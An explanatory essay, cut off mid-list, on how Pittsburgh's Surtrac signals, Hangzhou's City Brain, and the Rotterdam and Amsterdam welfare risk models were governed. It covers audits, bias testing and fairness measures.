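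The 2019 upgrade gave city staff more control. Through a web page called Rapid View, public works employees could watch each junction, see how much delay it was causing and change its minimum and maximum green times. An engineer who hears that people are waiting too long to cross a main road can lower the road's maximum green time, but the software still minimises vehicle delay within the new limit. Carnegie Mellon University does not list the weight given to a bus or a pedestrian among the settings that staff could change.

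Elected politicians were further removed from these decisions. Route Fifty's *Pittsburgh expanding test of traffic management system* (2015) reported that the board of the city's Stadium Authority approved the agreement to install Surtrac at 28 junctions on the North Shore. A stadium board has good reason to care about traffic after a game, but it is an odd body to decide how to weigh pedestrians' delays against drivers'. As with Chicago's yellow lights, a contract can settle such a question without anyone raising it. In its application for a federal Smart City grant, the City of Pittsburgh proposed another body, the SmartPGH Consortium, in which leaders "from all sectors" would lead infrastructure planning.

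Residents can learn more about Surtrac's method than about many commercial systems, because its developers published papers and a patent containing the formula. To check a particular intersection, residents would also need its limits on green time and a record of its delays. The 2022 slides proposed measuring delay separately for buses, bicycles, pedestrians, cars and trucks, and producing figures meaningful to decision makers and the public. With those figures, a council member could have seen, without reading any code, that the signals were reducing drivers' delays by making pedestrians wait longer.

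The expansion has been slow. Carnegie Mellon University's *Pittsburgh Upgrading to Smart Traffic With CMU Tech* projected adaptive signals at 126 junctions within three years, and by 2022 the plan covered nearly 150. Yet in October 2022 the slides still listed an "Advanced Multimodal Adaptive Signal System" among the city's upcoming purchases. That same month, Miovision, a Canadian company, bought Rapid Flow, according to Gowling WLG's *Miovision acquires Rapid Flow Technologies*. Miovision says that Surtrac now accounts for all modes of travel, including cycling.

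It is unclear how many of Pittsburgh's signals still ran Surtrac in 2026. The city's recent announcements are about safety and old equipment. The City of Pittsburgh's *City Awarded More Than $1.5 Million to Improve Intersection Safety* (2026) describes a state grant to replace outdated signals at three junctions. WPXI's *Grant will help upgrade traffic signals at dangerous Pittsburgh intersection* (2026) reports another grant that November for a junction where Mayor Corey O'Connor said upgrades had become a priority after two pedestrian deaths.

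### Hangzhou's City Brain

City Brain collects data from across a city. Hangzhou Municipal Government's *Hangzhou to unlock door for smart traffic management* (2018) described 4 billion sets of data from 26 urban management systems and a network of surveillance cameras that would monitor every vehicle on the streets. It also promised residents easy access to information on live traffic, routes and parking. This information would help drivers choose a road, but it would not show how the system divides green time between drivers, bus passengers and pedestrians.

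The platform has since spread beyond traffic. An earlier version, City Brain 2.0, included water monitoring to help prevent floods. Hangzhou Municipal Government's *Hangzhou launches City Brain 3.0, advancing smart governance* (2025) lists uses in managing low-altitude flights, detecting risks deep under roads and regulating the chemical trade. One part monitors geological surveys for construction risks and had issued 2,434 alerts across 1,743 projects, according to China Daily's article of the same title. In December 2025 the traffic police also put a humanoid robot at a junction in Binjiang District. Chen's *Hangzhou AI Traffic Robot Hits the Streets* (2025) reports that it waves drivers and pedestrians on in time with the lights and detects violations.

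City Brain would be harder to withdraw than Surtrac because it also serves flood control and planning, so many departments depend on it even if Hangzhou wants to change only the traffic signals. Pittsburgh's engineers can return one junction to its old signal plan and leave the rest alone.

Hangzhou and Alibaba developed City Brain together, and *Optimizing Urban Mobility in Hangzhou* (Hanxiang and Wai Yie, 2025) attributes its results partly to that partnership, in which the city supplied the mandate and cloud computing supplied the analysis. In May 2020 the standing committee of the municipal people's congress put City Brain on a list of 15 legislative projects, according to Hangzhou Municipal Government's *Hangzhou to enact legislation on City Brain system* (2020), and a city regulation has been in force since 2021. This is a more formal step than a vote by a stadium board. But a law about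 a whole platform settles whose delay counts only if the law, or a rule made under it, sets the weights or specifies who may set them. It remains unclear whether Hangzhou's signals count vehicles, people or something else.

There is also little evidence that City Brain has improved traffic. In 2018 a local official said it helped make traffic management more efficient. Hanxiang and Wai Yie report better traffic flow in pilot corridors and much faster emergency responses, but also continuing problems with data governance and public trust. Gains in pilot corridors are plausible, since adaptive control also seems to have helped drivers in Pittsburgh. But an evaluator from outside the partnership would have to compare those corridors with similar roads that kept their old signals to show that City Brain caused the gains.

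Other Chinese cities give more precise figures, which also come largely from official sources. Police in Shanghai say that an AI model at 360 junctions has raised average speeds by 12.9 per cent, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026). ITU's *Beijing’s autonomous intelligent signal light*, from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, reports that average speed rose by 15.6 per cent in a Beijing project and that travel time on major roads fell by 32.5 per cent. Those two numbers are hard to reconcile. Over a fixed distance,

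*change in travel time = 1 / 1.156 − 1 = −13.5%*

and a fall of 32.5 per cent would need speeds to rise by about 48 per cent. The figures may cover different roads or hours, but a reader cannot tell how much the signals helped without knowing which. Pittsburgh's overall results pass the same check. Average speed there rose by 34 per cent, which implies a 25 per cent fall in travel time, and the developers reported 26.

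### Engineering or transport policy

The engineers' best argument for delegation is that traffic changes faster than any official can respond, and no council could usefully vote on each extension of a green light. During the Pittsburgh pilot, a nearby bridge closed for almost six months. Stan Caldwell of Carnegie Mellon told Route Fifty that nobody had to retime the signals when it closed or reopened. Under fixed plans, the city would have had to send engineers twice or put up with bad timings for half a year.

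The old plans were not neutral either, and Surtrac at least applied one stated rule to every vehicle. Three of the four routes that got worse in the morning rush under Surtrac ran along Penn Circle, and the developers inferred from this that the earlier plan had favoured that road. If so, somebody had given Penn Circle extra weight without a vote, and drivers elsewhere had waited longer as a result.

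Critics answer that a stated rule can still be the wrong one, and that choosing it is transport policy. Counting vehicles gives a lone driver 40 times the weight of a passenger on the bus in the example. Adding up delay also treats one person's 100-second wait as equal to ten people's 10-second waits, though the long wait is the one that tempts someone to run across the road. Streetsblog NYC wanted pedestrians to get a few seconds' head start before cars turn, and credits such head starts with reducing deaths in New York. Software that minimised only vehicle delay would never give pedestrians a head start, because head starts delay drivers and the formula leaves out the lives they may save.

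Both arguments can be right. Engineers could keep control of the second-by-second schedule while elected politicians set the weight given to a bus passenger, the longest anyone should have to wait to cross, and the head start. The council would need an estimate of how each choice affects drivers, passengers and pedestrians, and the authority to make whichever company runs the system change the settings. It would not need to understand how the software discards schedules.

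A vote on the weights would not settle everything, because faster traffic may attract more drivers. Mobility Lab worried that the extra driving would make the streets as slow as before. Popular Science saw an opportunity to narrow the roads and give the space to pedestrians and cyclists, since cars that move efficiently need fewer lanes. Lightman hoped instead that traffic would flow well enough to make a separate bus lane unnecessary. That would keep the whole road open to cars, and if the extra drivers came, they would slow the buses too.

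## What Rotterdam's auditor found in its welfare risk scores

Rotterdam used a computer model to rank its about 30,000 welfare recipients by the risk that something was wrong with their benefits, and called in the people with the highest scores for a check. A computer program had derived the model's weights from old case files, so councillors had no weight to vote on, as a council would if it wanted to change how its traffic signals treat bus passengers. The city's own auditor criticised the model in April 2021, and the city stopped using it within months. Journalists later obtained a copy and found that it flagged people with weak Dutch more than twice as often as people with strong Dutch.

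### How the city built the ranking

Dutch municipalities pay basic welfare and carry out periodic re-examinations to check that recipients still qualify. An income consultant talks to the recipient and compares the benefit with the person's circumstances. Rotterdam agrees the number of re-examinations with its elected council every year, according to the municipality's privacy assessment, *PIA Rapportage* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023). The council therefore had a say in the number, but the city used the model to help choose whom to re-examine.

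The municipality of Rotterdam's internal draft report, *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), dates the welfare fraud analytics project from August 2016 to February 2018. City departments hired the consultancy Accenture and Rotterdam's university of applied sciences. The departments wanted to pay out less money in error, catch more fraudsters with the same staff, and bother fewer people who followed the rules.

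The first files the team received recorded many facts about recipients only as they stood after an investigation had ended. A model that used those facts would be relying on information about the outcome it was supposed to predict, but a model without them did no better than drawing names at random. The team had to request more data and ended up with 44 tables covering about 80,000 people, without a good description of what the tables contained.

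By 2020 the model used 315 variables. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology*, the technical account of an investigation by a journalists' organisation, lists age, gender, neighbourhood, relationships, language skills and dealings with the welfare office among them. Others recorded caseworkers' impressions, including comments on physical appearance. The model was a gradient boosting machine, which combines many small decision trees:

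1. The programmers supply records of past investigations, each with a label showing whether the investigator found a breach of the rules.
2. The first tree sorts people with up to nine questions, such as whether the person is a woman, and gives each resulting group a value.
3. The next tree corrects some of the errors that the first one left, and so on until there are 500 trees.
4. For each recipient, the program adds up the values from all the trees and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

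The label covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate fraud, so even a perfect score would not have measured dishonesty. The city ranked everyone and typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 people at the top, though it might skip someone it had examined the year before.

The project team tested an early version in 2017 by examining 151 high scorers and a control group of randomly chosen recipients. The city ended the benefit or reclaimed money in about 40 per cent of the high-scoring cases and 30 per cent of the control cases. It ended benefits altogether in 22 per cent of the high-scoring cases and 9 per cent of the control cases. The team estimated that using the scores for 3,000 re-examinations a year would save about €2 million.

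At those rates, calling in 1,000 high scorers would turn up about 100 more cases than calling in 1,000 people at random, but checks on about 600 of the high scorers would still find nothing. According to later internal documents, the model performed 50 per cent better than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at a graph of its performance for Lighthouse Reports, called it "essentially random guessing". The city's figures suggest this is an exaggeration, but the gain was modest for a system that needed hundreds of personal details about everyone on welfare.

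### What the old case files left out

The city knew the outcome only for people it had already investigated, and it had chosen them in different ways. Some came from random samples, some from anonymous tips, and others from themed investigations, which might cover every young man on welfare in one neighbourhood.

Mixing these methods can make groups look different when they are not. Suppose 20 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men have broken a rule. The city investigates 100 women after tips, which are often right, and finds 50 breaches. It investigates 100 men picked at random and finds 20. A model trained on these files would give women higher risk scores, although both groups break the rule at the same rate.

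This error comes from combining methods that find breaches at different rates and then treating the results as representative of the whole population. Investigating more women would not cause it by itself. If the city had picked 500 women and 100 men at random, it would have found breaches at about the same rate in both groups.

Rotterdam's training data was far from representative of its welfare recipients. About half the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with about 21 per cent in a random sample. People under 27 made up nearly 7 per cent of recipients, so a representative dataset would have included about 880 of them, but Rotterdam's had 52. Age was nevertheless the most important variable in the model, and younger people received higher scores.

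The city also retrained the model every year with new data that included cases the model had helped to select, so a group with undeserved high scores would supply more of the next year's cases. Training only on the random samples would have avoided most of these distortions but left the programmers with far fewer examples.

Older attitudes may also have shaped the choice of variables. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) trace a long history of official suspicion towards single mothers and migrant families in the Dutch welfare system. They argue that officials could have spotted the danger before launch by reading the list of variables, since almost none concerned what a person had done or was entitled to. On an importance scale where age scored 100, the time since the city had imposed a Dutch-language requirement scored 15, the number of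 children 11 and being a woman 10. Reading the list would have taken little effort and raised the right questions. But the importance figures measure only how much the model relied on each variable, so somebody still had to run the model to find out whether a variable raised or lowered the risk score.

### The council's own auditor

Rotterdam's auditor is the Rekenkamer, or court of audit, whose members the city council appoints under the Dutch Municipalities Act. They examine whether the city's government is lawful, effective and efficient. They choose their own subjects, though the council may ask for an investigation, and they may inspect any document the administration holds if they need it for their work. They cannot order the executive (the mayor and aldermen) to act, so their influence depends on what the council does with their reports.

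Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology") examined the city's use of algorithms, with the welfare model as an example. The auditor found that nobody had overall responsibility for algorithms and that developers and users did not consult each other enough. The city also had no complete list of the algorithms it used. For the welfare model, no one could trace how officials had settled ethical questions, and recipients could not find out what part their score had played in an invitation to a re-examination.

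The auditor warned that low literacy could act as a proxy, a variable that stands in for something else, and bias the results. It found that the city had not done enough to prevent this.

The auditor also found that the city did not evaluate whether algorithms worked better than its older methods. The 2017 pilot had compared the model with random selection, but the project team had too few cases to say whether the model also beat the housing profiles the city had used before.

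The executive accepted all six of the auditor's recommendations on responsibility, transparency and fairness, but some critics thought its response was too calm. FNV and Platform Burgerrechten (2021), a trade union federation and a civil rights group, wrote to the council within days to ask for an immediate halt to risk profiling in welfare. The executive had given an assurance that it did not base decisions directly on the algorithms' conclusions. The critics replied that European data-protection law already required this, so the city was claiming credit for obeying the law. The executive had also argued that risk selection spared other citizens from checks. The critics answered that this could not justify prejudice against the people selected.

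Their letter also reminded the council that in 2019 a majority of councillors had wanted to keep using SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, in two neighbourhoods. The councillors had been less cautious than the executive they were supposed to supervise. The mayor, Ahmed Aboutaleb, ended the project because he doubted that it was legal, and a court in The Hague later proved him right.

In July 2021 the city received a plan for closer control of its riskier algorithms. Wierenga, Verbeek and Al-Saqaff (2021), in *Governance voor de verantwoorde toepassing van hoog-risico-algoritmen in de gemeente Rotterdam*, proposed that officials ask three questions about each system:

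- Is it impossible to explain the algorithm fully and briefly to an average resident?
- Does the city act on the result without a person assessing it first?
- Could the city conceivably end up treating a person or business unjustly?

A "yes" or a doubt on any question would make the system high-risk. The city would then have to assess its risks, plan measures against them and enter the system in a public register. The welfare model would have been classed as high-risk on the first question alone, because a model with 500 decision trees can't be explained briefly to an average resident.

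The council adopted a first version of these rules in 2022, and the city proposed revisions in October 2025 (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2025). The city also created an Algorithm Advisory Board, but the board is set up to advise the executive (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2022), so it does not replace an auditor who reports to the council. Councillors asked the court of audit for a second investigation, which was much less critical than the first, according to gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*.

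### When and why the model stopped

Rotterdam suspended the model in mid-2021, a few months after the audit. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED link the suspension to the auditor's findings. The city told the journalists that its own tests had found bias it could not remove, even after changing the selection of variables four times. Both explanations are plausible, and the audit may have given officials a reason to take their test results seriously. The code included a script for checking whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

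Van Schie and colleagues used an August 2021 letter from Richard Moti, then alderman for work and income, to list the variables that the city had dropped. These included being a woman, spoken Dutch and psychological problems. The bias was hard to remove because the city kept a woman's age when she had her first child, so a model without the gender variable could still have identified mothers.

The city then worked on a replacement using only its own staff. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), the executive's answer to a councillor's questions, confirms that the city last used the old model in 2021 and describes work on the new one as paused. The newspaper AD had reported that the city called off the work altogether in June 2023. The decision to halt the replacement probably explains why some accounts say that Rotterdam gave up its algorithm in 2023.

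### Running the model from outside

The journalists could test the model because Rotterdam was unusually open and made a mistake. Lighthouse Reports (2023) had sent more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries. Its earlier investigation with the broadcaster VPRO, *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, had obtained Rotterdam's source code but no training data. In autumn 2022 the city agreed to hand over the model itself. For privacy reasons it still withheld the training data and sent charts of each variable instead. The reporters discovered that the file behind the charts contained the training data itself, without names or postcodes.

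They first scored those records and counted how many people from each group landed in the top tenth. Parents' share of the top tenth was about 1.7 times their share of all the records. But parents may also differ from other people in age, relationships and much else, so this did not show that having children raised the score.

For a stricter test, the reporters made copies of the file and changed one characteristic for everyone. They might make every person childless in one copy and a parent in another, leave the rest alone, and score both. Parents of one child now turned up in the top tenth only 1.09 times as often as expected, so most of the first difference had come from other characteristics. The same method gave these results:

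| Everyone in the first copy | Everyone in the second copy | How much likelier the city was to flag the first |
|---|---|---|
| Weak Dutch | Strong Dutch | about 2.2 times |
| Woman | Man | 1.25 times |
| Mother with money problems | Man with the opposite characteristics | almost 3 times |
| Migrant mother | Single Dutch man | more than 5 times |

The city seems not to have fully understood its own data. One variable recorded each person's language as a number, and many people had the number 0, which officials could not explain. The model flagged people with that code unusually often.

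The results apply only to the version from 2020 and 2021, and the changes sometimes produced unlikely people, such as someone over 60 with a young child. More importantly, the city withheld the outcomes of the investigations, so the journalists could show that people with weak Dutch received higher scores, but not whether they broke the rules more often or whether the model was wrong about them more often. These are different ways of judging fairness, and Amsterdam later had to choose between them. People who struggle with Dutch may well make more mistakes on Dutch forms. If so, the scores would be more accurate than they look, but the city would still be singling people out for needing help.

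While the city was still using the model, the auditor examined how the city was organised and found that no one was responsible, but it could describe bias only as a possibility. The journalists measured that bias, but they published almost two years after the city had stopped using the model, and they depended on the city's consent and its mistake with the charts. A court of audit has a legal right to see the city's documents, so with a copy of the model and the investigation results, it could probably have run all of the journalists' tests and the ones they had to leave out.

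### Does it help that a person decides?

Rotterdam's executive gave the council a serious defence of the model in 2023. It said that a re-examination was a routine conversation, not a fraud investigation, and that consultants followed the same procedure whether the model or a random draw had selected the person. According to the executive, consultants mostly found mistakes, and correcting them early helped recipients, who might otherwise run up large debts. It said fraud investigations always started from a specific tip or report and used no algorithm.

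Part of this is hard to reconcile with the project's own documents, since the city named the project after welfare fraud and listed a better chance of catching fraudsters among its aims. Lighthouse Reports found that some people the model flagged faced intensive investigations, including home visits in which officials reportedly counted toothbrushes. Thousands of people came under investigation and hundreds lost their benefits, fewer than the "tens of thousands" who were denied welfare according to Feathers in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*.

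In the pilot, however, about 60 per cent of the people with high scores kept their benefits and had nothing to repay, so the consultants were not simply approving whatever the model suggested.

But even perfect consultants could not have corrected an unfair selection. Suppose two groups each have 10,000 recipients, and 20 per cent of the files in each group contain an error. The city calls in 1,000 people from the first group and 200 from the second. The consultants judge every case correctly, finding 200 errors in the first group and 40 in the second. They also check 800 people from the first group whose files have no errors, compared with 160 from the second, so the first group still bears five times the burden.

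Ben Green of the University of Michigan made a broader case against relying on human review in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight described. They may defer to a computer's advice when it is wrong, or overrule it when it is right. Green argues that these policies then do harm by making a flawed system look safe and letting an agency shift the blame to its front-line staff. He proposes that agencies first show that an algorithm suits the task and that evidence supports any human oversight they plan. The public could then review and reject the plan.

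Green objects only to treating human review as sufficient, so his argument is compatible with the reply that removing the reviewer would be worse. If Rotterdam had cut benefits based on the score alone, most of the people who lost money in the pilot would have done nothing to justify it.

Defenders of human review can also argue that better procedures would stop consultants from deferring to the score. The score cannot sway consultants who don't know whether the model picked a person on their list or a random draw did. Rotterdam took some of these steps, using random samples alongside the model and telling consultants to treat everyone alike. It is unclear whether the consultants knew which people the model had picked. Hiding this from them would have protected their judgement, but it would not have changed who received an invitation.

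A third reply is that public review can also fail. The council had supported SyRI, and in 2018 it might easily have approved a model that was expected to produce more hits and €2 million a year. This is a fair warning about Green's remedy, but a council or an auditor can at least question how a system selects people, which a consultant in an interview room cannot do. In Rotterdam, the auditor and the city's own tests exposed the problem three years or more after the pilot.

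A city could still be justified in using risk scores to choose whom to re-examine. A commission convened by the organisation Algorithm Audit went through Rotterdam's variables one by one and judged the practice acceptable under strict conditions in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (2023). It would allow more of the variables if re-examinations were less about suspicion and more about service. FNV and Platform Burgerrechten had asked the city to help people with their paperwork instead of profiling them. A caseworker might reasonably use a recipient's weak Dutch as a reason to offer help with a form, before a mistake on it leads to a debt.

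## How Amsterdam tested a welfare algorithm and stopped it

Amsterdam spent about four years on Smart Check (*Slimme Check*), a model that labelled welfare applications as worth investigating or not. Unlike Rotterdam, the city tested its model for bias before using it on live applications. Officials found bias, corrected some of it, and tried the model on nearly 1,600 applicants in 2023. The results seemed to show a new bias, and the alderman for social affairs stopped the project that November. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, who were also biased, according to the city's own figures.

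### From application to investigation

Rotterdam's model ranked people already on welfare, whereas Smart Check assessed new applicants. An Amsterdam caseworker normally reads each application and sends any that look suspicious to the enforcement department. Its investigators can ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. The applicant may also have to wait longer for money. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, reports that more than half of the department's investigations found no wrongdoing. Harry Bodaar, a city welfare adviser and former fraud investigator, supplied the figures.

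Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. One internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

The city's entry in the national list of government algorithms, the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, sets out the procedure for the pilot:

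1. The model labels each application.
2. An enforcement employee checks whether a flagged application really deserves investigation.
3. If it does, another enforcement employee investigates and gives advice.
4. An employee of the income department decides whether to pay the benefit.

Staff could also send an unflagged application to enforcement. The city trained them not to trust the label too much, though Green's doubts about human oversight apply here too. A wrongly flagged applicant could still be cleared before anyone asked for bank statements.

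### How the model reached a score

Smart Check used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. Its final version left out gender, nationality and age, and its designers tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

The model was an explainable boosting machine, which is easier to follow than Rotterdam's 500 trees because it handles characteristics mostly one at a time. During training, the program uses one characteristic, such as the number of addresses, to make a small correction to its predictions, then does the same with the next, going through the whole list many times. It adds up the corrections for each characteristic to make a table that gives the points for each possible value. It can also build tables for pairs of characteristics.

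To score an application, the computer looks up the points and adds them to a starting value:

*z = starting value + points for addresses + points for assets + …*

It then converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

*score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))*

Amsterdam flagged applications that scored above 0.56. In an invented example with three characteristics, the starting value is −0.5, an earlier benefit adds 0.4, the applicant's assets add 0.3 and a second address adds 0.1. The total of 0.3 converts to a score of 0.57, so the computer flags the application. Without the second address, the total would be 0.2 and the score 0.55, just below the threshold.

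An official could tell this applicant exactly what had decided the score, and a councillor could read the tables and object to one of them. But the tables show only that investigators had more often found a problem in past cases involving a second address, which does not justify counting a second address against anybody.

The points also depend on the city's data being current. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital-rights group, gives the example of an applicant who once had too much money to qualify for welfare but no longer does. If the city has not updated its records, an algorithm will assess the applicant on money they used to have.

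Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes two other faults in the training cases. The city admitted that its staff had labelled cases subjectively, so a model could learn any prejudice they had. More than half of the cases were also labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. A model trained on so many suspicious cases is likely to flag too many ordinary ones unless somebody raises the threshold.

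### The Participation Council

Amsterdam asked its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte for advice, and all three approved the project. The Participation Council, an advisory body that represented the people Smart Check would score, did not approve it. The council had up to 15 members, including welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups.

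City staff presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to abandon the experiment. According to Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council considered it discriminatory to treat year of birth as a sign of risk. It also objected to the use of residents' data without transparency or democratic control. Finally, it thought it disproportionate to process so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities, since only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

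At that rate the city would process the data of about 33 applicants for each case of fraud. The model also looked for honest mistakes, but as in Rotterdam, those are a better reason to offer help than to send files to an enforcement department.

The team reduced the number of variables, removed age and continued. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported Smart Check because its members feared another scandal. Anke van der Vliet, one of those members, agreed that they had distrusted it from the start. Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam* nevertheless presents the project as an example of involving citizens. The council influenced which variables the model used but had no power over its main concern, whether the model should be built at all.

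### Which mistakes to share equally

To test for bias, the city first had to decide what counted as a fair result. Suppose a model screens two groups of 1,000 people each. In group A, 200 people need investigation, and in group B, 100 do. In each group, the model flags 60 per cent of the people who need investigation and 10 per cent of those who don't.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 120 | 60 |
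| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 90 |
| All flagged | 200 | 150 |

Lighthouse Reports describes four measures that a city could try to make equal. They give different verdicts on this model:

| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | all flagged / everyone | 20% | 15% |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged / everyone | 8% | 9% |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged / people who need no investigation | 10% | 10% |
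| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged / all flagged | 40% | 60% |

The model is fair by the false positive rate, because a person with nothing wrong is equally likely to be flagged in either group. But 60 per cent of flags are right in group A and only 40 per cent in group B, so if investigators treat all flags alike, a larger share of their investigations in group B will be needless.

The city could demand that 60 per cent of flags be correct in group B too. If the model still found the same 60 cases there, it would have to cut its wrong flags from 90 people to 40. The false positive rate in group B would then be 40 / 900, or 4.4 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in group A. If the groups need investigation at different rates and the model finds the same share of those cases in each, it can equalise both the share of correct flags and the false positive rate only by making no wrong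 flags.

A more accurate model can improve on several measures at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in claiming that reducing a gap on one measure will always widen it on another. But cities rarely have a much more accurate model available and usually have to choose which measure to improve.

Amsterdam chose the false positive share because officials wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly and thought the false discovery rate was too narrowly focused on efficiency. The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because a city only has to check the people it flags. To calculate the false positive rate, it would also need to know how many unflagged applications were in order.

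The choice affected how serious the bias in the original model appeared:

| Original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| All flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged. Among people whose applications needed no investigation, non-Dutch applicants were 70 per cent more likely to be investigated. But the false discovery rate, the share of flags that were wrong, was higher for Dutch applicants.

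These figures imply that, in the data, staff considered about 60 per cent of non-Dutch applications and 47 per cent of Dutch ones worth investigating. A smaller share of the non-Dutch group could therefore be wrongly flagged, which kept its false positive share down. Amsterdam's measure describes the burden on each group as a whole but understates the extra risk to a non-Dutch applicant who had done everything right.

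Every measure except statistical parity also relies on staff to judge which flags were wrong. If staff were harder on non-Dutch applicants, they would have recorded some wrong flags as right, and the true bias against those applicants would be larger than the table shows.

Amsterdam had expertise in such questions. It wrote its own *Fairness Handbook* in 2022, according to *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026). But officials chose the measure and tested the model against it before the elected city council had heard of the project.

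### Correcting the model

For the first test, the team ran the model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. In May 2022, the results showed that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

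The city also tested its caseworkers, which was more unusual. Their tendencies were the opposite of the algorithm's, and they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The team knew the city would cancel the project unless they corrected the model's bias, so they reweighted the training data. In an invented example, staff have labelled 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants as worth investigating. The programmers count each labelled Western applicant as 1.25 cases and each labelled non-Western applicant as about 0.83, so that both totals come to 50. They swap the two weights for applicants without the label. In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts the label, so the model is less likely to rely on characteristics that stand in for nationality.

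After reweighting, Western and non-Western applicants in the test data had almost the same false positive share, and so did Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. De Koning, who joined after the reweighting, thought the results justified continuing.

However, the team had corrected only for nationality. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting widened the difference. The city did not know this because it had not checked whether applicants had children. Lighthouse Reports found it later by asking the city to run more tests on the data and send back the totals.

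Hans de Zwart, a former director of Bits of Freedom who advised the city on its algorithms, had warned about this kind of problem. A model might treat migrants fairly on average but still be unfair to migrant women, and if the city fixed that, the model might be unfair to migrant women in certain postcodes. Checking every combination soon becomes impossible. Eight yes-or-no characteristics make 256 combinations, so a pilot with 1,600 applicants would average about six people in each.

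*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes a tool that searches for groups with unusual results without needing to know anyone's sex or ethnicity, and reports a test of it on a system that selected Dutch students for checks. Such a tool could have pointed the city to parents or another group that nobody had thought to test, but a group of six people would still have been too small to judge.

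### The live pilot

The pilot ran from April to July 2023 according to the Algorithm Register, or between June and August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

The Pulitzer Center article reports that the model flagged more applications than the old process and was no better at identifying the ones that deserved attention. The pattern of wrong flags had also changed:

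| | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch more often | women more often |
| Original model | non-Dutch about 30% more often | men 14% more often |
| After reweighting | about equal | men still more often |
| Live pilot | Dutch more often | women 22% more often |

Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was too low, as one would expect from the training data. The city could have flagged fewer people by raising it. The change in bias is harder to explain. Reweighting had balanced the old cases, but the new applicants may have differed from them in ways that made the correction too strong.

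The city viewed the results more favourably. According to Open Research Amsterdam's summary of the final evaluation, the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

The claims about performance are hard to settle because it is unclear what the city compared the model with. The joint investigation describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports' technical account says the model fully replaced the old process. If no caseworker independently screened the same applications, nobody can be sure how well a caseworker would have done on them.

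The two accounts of bias are easier to reconcile, because a difference can be present among 1,600 applicants and still be too small to rule out chance. Suppose half of them were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men and 98 of the 800 women, which is 22 per cent more. Even if the model wrongly flagged men and women at the same rate in the long run, about 15 per cent of such pilots would produce a difference at least this large in either direction. These numbers are invented, but a difference of this size could explain why the city found the evidence inconclusive when the journalists, using much the same data, reported a bias.

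### What result would have been good enough

The pilot's four published goals were to detect more unlawful applications, reduce the proportion of false positives, reduce bias, and make decisions easier to understand. These goals are sensible, but none includes a target for how much to improve. In its register entry, the city said it would decide after the pilot whether the new method was better.

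Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project because it could not meet the condition of preventing unwanted discrimination "with certainty", in Open Research Amsterdam's words. No pilot could have met that condition, and the caseworkers would not have met it either.

The city had apparently not decided how much doubt about bias it would accept in an algorithm. In October 2023, after the pilot, the regional court of audit urged the executive to discuss with the council how certain it should be that an algorithm was free of bias. It also wanted the executive itself to make decisions about fairness. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), the mayor and aldermen agreed to both and promised proposals for the first half of 2024. The exchange concerned the city's algorithms in general, but the city had needed an answer for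 Smart Check before April 2023.

A withdrawal condition written before the pilot could have specified:

- the fairness measure and the groups to compare, including parents;
- the largest gap the city would accept;
- the number of applications needed to detect such a gap;
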